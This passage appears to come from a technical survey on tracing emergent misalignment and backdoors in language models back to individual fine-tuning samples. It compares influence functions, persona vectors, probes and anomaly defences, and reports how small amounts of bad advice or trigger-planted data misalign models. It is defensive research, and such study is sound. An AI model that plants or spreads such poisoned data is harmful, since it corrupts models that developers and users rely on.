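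Training on 5% of the data, or 295 samples, was enough to misalign the model, and a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to about 60%, depending on which 5% was used. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned, so even the least influential samples do harm when they are the only training data. Yet removing the least influential fifth from the full dataset made the model worse. As a group, these samples are damaging compared with the original model but helpful by the leave-out measure, probably because they dilute worse advice. Part of the difference between samples is how well they teach the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20%, the model gave bad advice in the original field slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

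### A classifier that separates better and filters worse

WildGuard had a disadvantage in these experiments, because it correctly judged all the advice unsafe and could rank samples only by its confidence. Paulo and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture of half good advice and half bad. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. When each method was used to remove the 20% of samples it ranked worst, all the samples removed using WildGuard were bad advice, compared with 96% of those removed using the influence scores. But models trained on the remaining data were slightly less misaligned when the influence scores had been used.

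The advantage was small, and WildGuard's filtering also worked well here. Still, the influence scores removed fewer pieces of bad advice, so the pieces they removed must have been more damaging. The AUC doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how well a score separates bad advice from good.

It is unclear why some bad advice damages a model more than the rest. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each sample for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. A sample's length and the model's loss on it predicted very little.

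The extreme samples fit this partial explanation. One of the ten most influential told a mobile developer to wait for NASA to invite them to be a lead scientist. One of the ten least influential recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience, which is unhelpful but not outrageous. The ratings suggest that people reading the samples would often misjudge which are more influential, though they might have ranked these two correctly.

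### Seeds, models and where the damage lies

A ranking that changes completely with the random seed is not a sound basis for judging a sample. *f-INE* (2025) measures this variation by dividing the standard deviation of a sample's score across three seeds by the size of its average score. This ratio was 64% lower for the paper's own score, which is designed to allow for training randomness, than for the gradient score LESS. Stable scores can still be inaccurate, however. They can also conflict with each other. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behaviour of models for tabular data, reports stability of 0.85 for influence functions and 0.80 for TracIn, but notes that the two can disagree about which training data matters even when each is reproducible.

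In the bad-advice experiments, influence rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models agreed much less. For car advice, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), even two models from the same family, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, shared only 41.5% of their top-ranked samples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones.

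The damage a sample does seems to depend partly on the model trained on it. When Paulo and colleagues filtered training data for OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the models, each model's own scores generally worked best. A model's own scores would have no special advantage if each sample did a fixed amount of damage and models only estimated it with different errors. Retraining gives better evidence on this than the correlations, which can't rule out that explanation because nobody knows the true effect of each sample. Scores from other models had a weaker but still useful effect, so some of what makes a sample harmful carries over between models.

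*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data had highly correlated effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, even though the smaller model used 175 times less compute. This is a reason not to exaggerate the differences. But the experiment compared whole training distributions, where differences between individual samples could easily average out.

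It therefore makes more sense to attribute damage to a sample and a model together. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) likewise defines one sample's influence on another only with respect to a particular dataset and training algorithm. In fine-tuning, the definition must also include the starting model. A supplier's sample could be among the most damaging for one customer's model and unremarkable for another's, so a single harm score for the sample would mislead at least one customer.

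### Exact measures can disagree

Approximation errors explain only some of the disagreement between measures. To separate the causes, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where the researchers could compute the quantities accurately. They varied the outcome function, the change made to the sample, and the model's response to that change one at a time.

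Changing how a sample's effect is measured could alter the ranking of samples. Measuring the model's raw output for a class gave a significantly different order from measuring its loss, and removing a sample gave a different order from increasing its weight. The response to a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the response after the model settles at a new minimum. Gradient dot products estimate the first response and influence functions estimate the second, so the two methods could disagree completely even if neither contains an error.

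When two scores disagree, it helps to check whether they estimate the same quantity before asking which is more accurate. If they do, at least one is wrong, and retraining can help decide which. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on how the score will be used. This may partly explain why *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, detection of toxic or biased data, and fact tracing, found no method that was best at every task.

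### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The best way to screen for poisoned samples depends on what the defender will do with the results. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes detection before training as a search for metrics that distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. That is a sensible aim for a defender who can discard everything suspicious, and a content classifier may be enough if the poison looks harmful. A defender who can inspect only a few hundred samples would do better to rank them by damage. The ranking should be computed using the model the defender intends to train, ideally after a short trial run, because the link between insecure code and harmful answers was weak or absent until the models had become misaligned.

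| Purpose | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before training | Gradient or influence scores from a trial run of the same model, alongside a content classifier | Only the ranking matters, and it must take little compute per sample. The classifier finds openly harmful samples, and the scores can find damaging ones that look innocent. |
| Tracing a fault | Influence scores for the faulty answer compared with a harmless one in the same format, then retraining without the suspects under several seeds | The scores narrow the search to one behaviour. Retraining shows whether the fault would have been smaller without those samples. |
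| Estimating worst-case risk | The largest attack success rate found by adding samples chosen for their joint effect, on the model in question | Scores for existing samples say nothing about samples that someone could still add, and the strongest single samples may not form the most damaging set. |
| Sharing responsibility | Shapley values, calculated per supplier | They add up to the total damage, and copies from one supplier cannot hide each other's effect. |

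## Measuring damage along directions inside the model

Gradient scores compare each training sample with particular bad answers, so they can pick out samples that only share those answers' wording or format. Another approach is to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a harmful trait, such as malice or flattery, and measure how far each sample pushes the model in that direction. The scores of this kind that take the least compute need neither gradients nor a fine-tuned model, so a developer can calculate them before training.

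### Finding a direction

At each layer, a language model typically has a few thousand activations per token. Averaging them over an answer's tokens gives a single list $a$, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept direction $v$ is a list of the same length, usually scaled so that $\lVert v\rVert=1$. The dot product $v\cdot a$ is the answer's projection onto $v$, or how far it lies along that direction.

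The idea that meanings lie along straight lines predates chatbots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces it to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained one for each of seven behaviours, including a habit of telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. They had a language model write some answers that showed the behaviour strongly and some that showed the opposite, then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart by their activations. The regression's weights $w$ give the direction, and the score of a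 training document $x$ is

$$s(x)=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\big(a(x)-\mu\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the training documents. Subtracting $\mu$ shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on the projection.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. It approximates any list of activations as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a very large collection:

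$$a\approx b+\sum_j c_j\,d_j,\qquad\text{with most }c_j=0$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature. The "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o was one of 2.1 million such features. To find it, they measured how much each feature's activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice and kept 1,000 candidates. They then added each candidate's direction to the model's activations to see whether this made its answers misaligned. Ten features passed this test and also reduced misalignment when their directions were subtracted from the activations of misaligned models.

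A persona vector starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Toward Steering LLM Personality* summarises how it works. For the trait "evil", a language model wrote pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and 40 neutral questions, such as one about how to treat animals. The model under study answered each question ten times under each instruction. If $S^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait and $S^-$ the set that do not, the persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

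$$v=\frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i\in S^+}a_i-\frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j\in S^-}a_j$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, cancels out.

### Projection difference

A training answer may lie far along the "evil" direction simply because the prompt asked for a crime story. Projection difference allows for this by comparing the training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model itself gives to the same prompt $x$ before fine-tuning:

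$$\text{PD}(x,y)=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average $(5,4)$ over its evil answers and $(1,1)$ over its helpful ones. The difference is $(4,3)$. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$. The table applies $v$ to three training samples.

| Training sample | Training answer | Model's own answer | Projections | Projection difference |
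|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad career advice | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | 2.8 and 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Crime story | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | 5.0 and 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Opening hours in a table | (4, −3) | (1, 1) | 1.4 and 1.4 | 0 |

The crime story has the highest projection, but the model would have written something similar anyway, so training on it should add little. The career advice differs much more from what the model would have said, and most of the difference lies along the harmful direction. The opening hours differ the most, by 5 units, but none of that difference lies along the harmful direction.

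Chen and colleagues extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and hallucination from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then measured how much further the training answers in eight fine-tuning datasets lay along each vector than the models' own answers did. The larger this difference was, the more the model showed that trait after fine-tuning.

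The same calculation gives each sample a score, so a developer can flag the highest-scoring ones before training. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's personality* reports that the method caught some samples that weren't obviously bad to a person and that a language-model judge had missed. This is encouraging for screening, but the correlation with later behaviour was found for whole datasets, so it doesn't establish that any one sample's score is accurate.

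### Concept Influence

Projection difference uses only the model as it was before fine-tuning, and makes no attempt to calculate what training on the sample would do to the parameters. Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, does attempt this. It keeps the influence function but changes the outcome function, from the loss on a bad answer to the activation along a concept direction:

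$$D_v(z)=-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ moved the model's activations on the test input towards the trait. Kowal and colleagues took their test inputs from the fine-tuned model's answers, usually the five that showed the trait most strongly.

One fine-tuned model, when asked about getting revenge, recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training samples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated and added up the influence of each group. The ordinary influence function gave the highest totals to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence gave the highest totals to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, whose influence came mostly from the misaligned half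 of the training data.

### What the cheaper scores leave out

Kowal and colleagues show that a series of simplifications leads from Concept Influence to projection difference. They begin by replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. Apart from a constant factor, this leaves a dot product of two gradients:

$$-\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big]\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

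This discards the curvature of the loss, and with it how firmly the other samples hold the parameters in place.

The chain rule then rewrites the same quantity without further loss. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of rates at which the activations for input $x$ change with the parameters, and let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The score is

$$-v^\top J(x_{\text{test}})\,J(z)^\top g(z)$$

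The product of the two $J$ matrices describes how a parameter change from training on $z$ carries over to the test input. Setting this product to the identity matrix leaves $-v\cdot g(z)$, which doesn't depend on the test input. Using this score means assuming that training on car advice moves the activations for a question about money exactly as it moves those for the car advice. This is a large assumption for emergent misalignment, because the harm appears on questions unlike the training data.

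Kowal and colleagues then replace $-g(z)$ with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer, which gives projection difference. They present the relation as approximate, and the replacement discards the loss. If the model already gives the training answer almost the same probability as its own, training on it changes the model little, yet the activations for the two answers may still differ greatly.

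Without the model's own answer, the score is $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. It saves time by not generating an answer to every training prompt, but it ignores what the model would have done anyway. In the two-dimensional example, Vector Filter ranks the crime story above the bad career advice, 5.0 to 2.8, while projection difference ranks them the other way round.

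*STRIDE* (2026) argues that scores based on activations typically rely on similarity and do not model how training data affects predictions. This criticism applies to the last two scores but much less to Concept Influence. *STRIDE* proposes learning changes to the activations that imitate retraining on subsets of the data, then using those changes to estimate each sample's influence.

### Tests on half-harmful data

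Kowal and colleagues tested all these scores on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, scored every sample, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones and retrained. A language model then graded how evil the retrained models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

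In all four datasets, removing the highest-scoring samples substantially reduced the evil score, and Concept Influence worked better than the ordinary influence function. Vector Filter and projection difference, the two scores that need little compute, did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad training answers resemble the evil answers in the test. On the mathematics mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes found none of the harmful samples, and projection difference became less reliable than the influence-based scores. A wrong sum doesn't resemble an evil answer, so its activations may reveal little about the harm that training on it does to the model's other answers.

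The scores that take less compute can also do better. When the trait was sycophancy, projection difference was the best score for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway. For both traits in Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary influence function did worse than the scores based on a direction.

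The table gives the time taken to score 1,000 samples from the opinions dataset. The times for the first two scores exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

| Score | Seconds | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | Fine-tuned model |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Fine-tuned model and a direction |
| Projection difference | 142 | Original model and a direction |
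| Vector Filter | 57 | Original model and a direction |

Concept Influence therefore provides a better target but saves no time. Projections save time because they don't use gradients. In a summary of their work, Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based scores when the training data is very different from the situations in which the harm appears, and projections when the two are similar.

Training on the full insecure-code dataset, half of which was harmless secure code, gave an evil score of about 1. Training on only the most influential samples gave a score around ten times as high, but part of the increase may come from leaving out the secure code. Showing that the chosen samples were unusually damaging would require comparing them with a random selection of insecure code of the same size.

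The scores also disagreed about individual samples. Those based on a direction, including Concept Influence, nearly always correlated more strongly with each other than the two scores that take little compute did with the ordinary influence function. Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, and a weaker one on medical advice. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the scores measure two different notions of influence. Gradient-based scores estimate how a sample would change the model's parameters and hence its answers, while projections measure how closely a sample's activations match the trait before training. When half the data is harmful, any two scores that separate good samples from bad will correlate to some extent, so the scores could agree even less about which bad samples are worst.

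Rosser and Lee ran a similar comparison and got a different ranking of methods. They mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 samples it ranked worst and retrained the model. Their activation-shift score compares how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a sample with how it changed them on questions that bring out the bad behaviour.

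| Method | Bad samples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge did best, as expected when bad advice is easy to recognise by reading it. The activation-shift score removed 191 fewer bad samples than the influence function, but the model retrained without the samples it removed gave half as many misaligned answers. Unless training noise explains the gap, the bad samples it removed were more damaging. In the bad-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues, the influence function had this kind of advantage over a content classifier.

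### Harm that nobody planted

Real fine-tuning data isn't divided into halves labelled good and bad. Kowal and colleagues also worked with the English part of OASST1, a public collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees in which about 2–3% of the content is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole English part raised a benchmark score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful to developers, and Vector Filter is the score that takes the least compute. But less training would by itself tend to leave the evil score closer to its starting value, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

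Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traces a fault that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B. After its initial fine-tuning, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. It was then trained with direct preference optimisation, in which each training sample contains a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one, and the model learns to favour the accepted answer. After this stage, it still refused the plain request, but complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

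Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before this stage and complied after it. For each, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and they averaged the results into one direction $v$. They scored each training sample by the cosine similarity between $v$ and the difference between its two answers:

$$s(z)=\cos\big(v,\;a(x,y_{\text{accepted}})-a(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

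This closely resembles projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own answer. Because it is a cosine, it doesn't measure how far apart the two answers are. In the highest-ranked samples, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected answer refused.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 samples and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than with a language-model judge or a gradient-based score. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those samples reduced it by 78% but also slightly reduced mathematical ability. After the direction was found, scoring the dataset cost about \$30, compared with \$320 for the gradient-based score and \$500 for the judge.

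For judging single samples, however, the top of the ranking matters most, and the direction was better at identifying a large harmful group than the few worst samples in it. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the smallest number of samples they tried, choosing them with either the judge or the gradient-based score reduced the behaviour more than choosing them with the direction.

They also grouped the data by source. Twenty language models had written the training answers, and removing every sample that involved four of them cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. But each way of ranking the samples gave a different set of four models. The most effective set came from comparing each sample with the 150 differences separately and keeping its highest similarity. Averaging the 150 differences into one direction had apparently obscured the distinctions between several kinds of harmful sample.

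Sometimes no group of samples is responsible in this sense. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 ordinary training documents and tried to remove seven behaviours that appeared, such as bold formatting and a liberal lean. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores generally did no better than removing a random 10%, whether the scores came from probes, activations, gradients or a judge. Filtering clearly affected only the refusal of harmful requests. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the training data did not make the model use bold in fewer answers.

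They suggest that the model had already acquired most of these behaviours in earlier training, as parts of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of them. In such a case, every document's leave-one-out effect is probably close to zero, even if its projection is high.

### Knowing the direction in advance

For all these projections, someone must first choose the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector based on chosen traits cannot screen for kinds of failure nobody has anticipated. It also shows that a projection can miss differences in damage even when the chosen traits seem relevant.

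Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model false versions of 12 recent news facts, using two sets of training answers for each fact. For the first set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a description of a world in which the false fact was true. They deleted these prompts before fine-tuning, so the Qwen model saw only questions and answers. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first set caused more misalignment than the second.

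Both sets projected further than truthful answers along directions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two sets scored about the same on all eight traits tested, so the projections detected the falsehood but didn't predict which set would do more damage. Content filters were even less useful, flagging at most 2.2% of any false dataset.

A different direction, a linear probe for truthfulness, did track the damage. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used it to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the true fact as true. Among the models trained on answers written under orders, the probe's reading correlated at 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers to one set of test questions. The models that still represented the fact as true while stating the falsehood were the most misaligned. But this can be measured only after fine-tuning, and a developer who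 had settled on eight personality traits would have had no particular reason to measure it.

One reply is that comparing models can reveal the direction. Kowal and colleagues trained a language model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They then used crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that can find features across several layers, to compare features from clean and backdoored versions of the model and data. Some features appeared only as a result of the backdoor training. When they ranked the training samples by influence on these features, the planted samples came near the top, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946. They selected the features without using any knowledge of the trigger or the hostile text. This is a good answer in principle, but the model had only 33 million parameters, and the test measured how well the method found planted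 samples rather than how much damage each one did.

Xiao and Aranguri suggest another way to avoid naming a trait. They computed how the model's answers to randomly selected real user prompts had shifted between the two stages of training, and compared each shift with the difference between the two answers in each training sample. Clustering the similarities produced groups of prompts and samples. One group concerned longer greetings, and two concerned compliance with harmful requests. They do not claim that clustering alone would have led them to the specific fault with format instructions.

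Both replies require a model that has already learned from the suspect data, so they suit an investigator better than someone screening data before training. A short trial training run could produce such a model. Even then, clustering depends on prompts that bring out the change, so it could miss a backdoor if the test prompts don't contain its trigger.

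## Whether an explanation can serve as a measure of damage

Qiu does not say how interpretability and the quality of poisoning samples might be related, but the survey contains a hint. After describing the attack on spam filters, Qiu asks whether anyone could extract the harmful features from the attack messages, and whether the same messages would damage other models, and calls these current topics in interpretability and neighbouring fields. An argument that an explanation can measure damage would need three premises:

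1. The explanation identifies what in the model produces the harmful behaviour.
2. An investigator can trace that part of the model to individual training samples.
3. The strength of a sample's trace equals the damage it did.

How many of these premises hold depends on whether the explanation consists of training samples, parts of the input or features inside the model.

### Explanations made of training samples

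Suppose the comment filter lets an abusive comment through, and an investigator explains the error by listing training samples with their leave-one-out effects. Saying that a sample explains the error then means that the error would have been smaller without it. The sample's damage is defined the same way, so the explanation and the measure are the same number, and the third premise is true by definition.

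The answer to Qiu's question is therefore yes, but using an explanation as the measure adds nothing. Training noise, masking and the choice of outcome function cause the same problems as before. For example, when two samples mask each other, the list would show neither as a cause.

When the scores are only estimates, the third premise has to be tested empirically. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, RepT found nearly all the backdoor samples, but the tests did not measure how much damage each sample did. Even an accurate score may not explain much in the everyday sense. Influence scores predicted which bad advice would do more harm without showing why.

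### Scores for parts of an input

Feature attribution explains one answer by giving each part of the input a score. Saliency methods use gradients, measuring how quickly the output changes as the numbers that represent a word change. Other methods use Shapley values, with the words of an input in place of training samples. The score of a word $w$ is an average over all the orders in which the words could be added:

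$$\text{score}(w)=\text{average of }\big[f_\theta(P\cup\{w\})-f_\theta(P)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of words already present and $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to its answer. Both terms use the same parameters $\theta$ and differ only in the input. The Shapley value of a training sample instead compares different models on the same test inputs.

Suppose the comment filter gives the label "harmless" a probability of 0.50 for an empty comment, 0.03 for an insult, 0.99 for the trigger phrase and 0.95 for both together. The trigger raises the probability by 0.49 when added to the empty comment and by 0.92 when added to the insult, so its score is the average, 0.705. The insult's score, calculated the same way, is −0.255. These scores explain well why the comment with both got through, but any filter with these four probabilities gives the same scores, whether one poisoning sample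 installed the backdoor or a hundred did.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, base a defence on this kind of explanation. For each token $k$ they calculate $A_k$, the attention it receives from all the tokens, averaged over the model's attention heads. (Attention weights control how much the model draws on one token when processing another.) They also calculate $G_k$, the length of the gradient of the model's chosen output with respect to the numbers that represent the token. With $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ as the averages over the input, the anomaly score of an input $x$ is

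$$\psi(x)=\max_k\;\big(A_k-\bar A\big)\,\frac{G_k}{\bar G}$$

The attention from each token sums to 1, so the mean attention received, $\bar A$, is also 1. Suppose the tokens in a four-token comment receive attention of 0.6, 2.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and have gradients of length 1, 5, 1 and 1. The second token scores $(2.2-1)\times(5/2)=3.0$, and the others have negative scores. If the highest score exceeds a threshold set on clean inputs, the defence changes one or two characters in that token and runs the model again.

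Das and colleagues tested the defence on BERT and two related models, with three attacks and three datasets of film reviews and news. The attack success rate fell to zero in all nine tests with BERT, and to 9% or less in 26 of the 27 tests overall. In the remaining test, an attack that learns which words to substitute still succeeded 20.1% of the time against ALBERT, a compact model, on short film reviews. Clean accuracy in that test was about ten points lower than with any other defence. Fine-tuning the poisoned models on clean data left the attack success rate between 38% and 100%.

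The score is therefore good at finding a backdoor's trigger, at least when the trigger is one short, rare word. But it depends only on the finished model and the text, so a sentence gets the same score whether or not the model trained on it. A developer could run the defence over the training set to find the samples that contain the trigger, but this would not show which of them mattered. Muhamed and colleagues found that the choice of samples can make a large difference.

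Explanations in words have the same limitation as the anomaly score. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) looks for a mismatch between the label a language model assigns to a text and the reason it gives, without assuming that the reason is faithful. If the attacker may have manipulated the reason too, the method also checks whether the quoted evidence supports the label by itself. The method judges inputs to a finished model, so it does not support the second or third premise.

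### Finding the responsible features

Internal features give the best support for the first premise, because researchers can change them and measure the effect. Vetter and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice, and picked about 30 features per model whose activation differed between the two and whose descriptions seemed relevant. They added each feature to the activations of a well-behaved model, and about a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "harmful jailbreak persona", made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on the worst of the harmful advice. Features drawn at random from those that had shifted most caused almost no misalignment.

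Other tools can locate a cause without the training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find those behind planted backdoors and emergent misalignment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data.

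Still, a feature that can cause misalignment is not necessarily the one that caused it in a given model. Vetter and colleagues found that in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment when added did not reliably restore good behaviour in misaligned models. Restoring a protective feature sometimes worked very well. In Llama 3.1, fine-tuning on bad medical advice had weakened a feature connected with the assistant's role, and strengthening it again cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Some of the damage may therefore consist of weakened safeguards, which an investigator looking only for a harmful persona would miss.

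If features are to link a sample to its damage, the calculation needs two quantities for each feature:

$$D(z)\approx\sum_j\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial c_j}\,\Delta c_j(z)$$

Here $c_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the test questions, and $\Delta c_j(z)$ is how much training on the sample $z$ changes it. The other factor is how much the outcome $\phi$ worsens as the feature's activation rises. Suppose a sample raises a harmful persona feature by 0.2 units, and each unit adds 10 points of misalignment. The sample also raises a refusal feature by 0.1 units, and each unit removes 15 points. Counting only the persona feature gives 2 points of damage, but the refusal feature removes 1.5, so the total is 0.5.

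Steering experiments estimate how the outcome depends on a feature, but they do not measure how far one sample moved that feature, which the second premise requires.

### Web documents that activate a harmful persona

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace 23 harmful features to human-written text. They ranked a million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, by each feature's average activation over the document's tokens. Descriptions of manipulative villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic political commentary ranked near the top.

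They then fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. As expected, the feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 most amplified features.

Misalignment did not follow reliably. For three of the features, the researchers turned documents into answers to matching prompts, removing clutter from the web pages but keeping the human author's content and tone. They also had a language model write new prompts and answers based on the same documents. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 training samples and the same learning rate throughout.

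| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, reformatted | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Machine-written pairs based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Machine-written pairs based on random documents | 4.0% | Comparable to the row above |

Incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, which may hide some harm in the first row. Among coherent answers only, the rates in the first two rows are roughly 6.7% and 11.5%, a narrower gap. Each rate in the table comes from 240 answers, of which 11 were misaligned in the first row and 25 in the second. Results from the other models are consistent with this. None of the reformatted human-written sets produced more misalignment than the 4.6% in the table, and most left many answers incoherent.

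This result contradicts the third premise, at least for a trace based on activation. The documents that activated the persona most strongly did little of the expected damage, while machine-written text with similar content did more. A document's activation measures how the model responds to the document, which is neither of the two quantities in the formula. Even a large change in a feature's activation is a poor guide to harm, because the features whose activation changed most during fine-tuning on bad advice were not the ones that caused the most misalignment when steered.

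The second premise is also in doubt. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. The companies have not published the models' pretraining data, so the million documents are a substitute for it. The ranking therefore links a feature to a kind of text, not to samples known to have shaped that feature.

### What a defender of the argument can reply

A defender can object that fine-tuning is the wrong test because the documents may have done their harm during pretraining, by helping to create the persona that bad advice later attaches to the assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest something similar as one interpretation of their results. They could not afford the direct test, which would be to pretrain models with and without such documents.

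This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't restore the third premise. On this account, a villain story causes damage only if the model is later fine-tuned on bad advice. The story and the advice are then complementary, like two samples that install a backdoor only together. Because the story's damage depends on fine-tuning data that may not exist yet, no activation measured on the story alone can equal that damage.

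The defender can also cite the comparison with random documents. Across the models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5) when the machine-written pairs came from documents the features responded to. The content therefore contributes to the harm, which supports the weaker premise that the trace predicts damage on average. That may be enough for screening a corpus, but it is not enough for a damage figure, because rewriting the same content changed how much harm it did. It is also unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording caused that change.

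The best reply is that average activation was a poor way to trace a feature. Concept Influence estimates how training on a sample would move the activations, so it could in principle register differences in format and wording that average activation misses. But then the influence function measures the damage, and the explanation supplies only the outcome function. This still helps when the alternative is the loss on one bad answer, which depends on the answer's format as well as its harm. To express the result as damage to behaviour, an evaluator would also need to multiply it by the feature's effect under steering and check the product against retraining.

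### Judging behaviour without the training data

Someone who downloads a model usually cannot trace its behavior to its training samples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether any trusted sample can explain an answer, rather than which training sample caused it. The defender needs the model and a small set $V$ of samples on which the model is known to work normally.

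The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by sampling parameters near the trained ones. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The basic score of an input $x$ is its average correlation with the trusted samples:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z\in V}\operatorname{corr}_\theta\Big(\ell(z,\theta),\;\ell\big((x,\hat y),\theta\big)\Big)$$

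Here $\hat y$ is the answer the original model gave, so the method needs no correct label. A low score means the trusted samples do not explain the answer. A backdoor must leave clean predictions intact, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it depends mainly on directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss on clean data. The covariance of two losses is approximately an influence function with damping, so the method is closely related to training data attribution.

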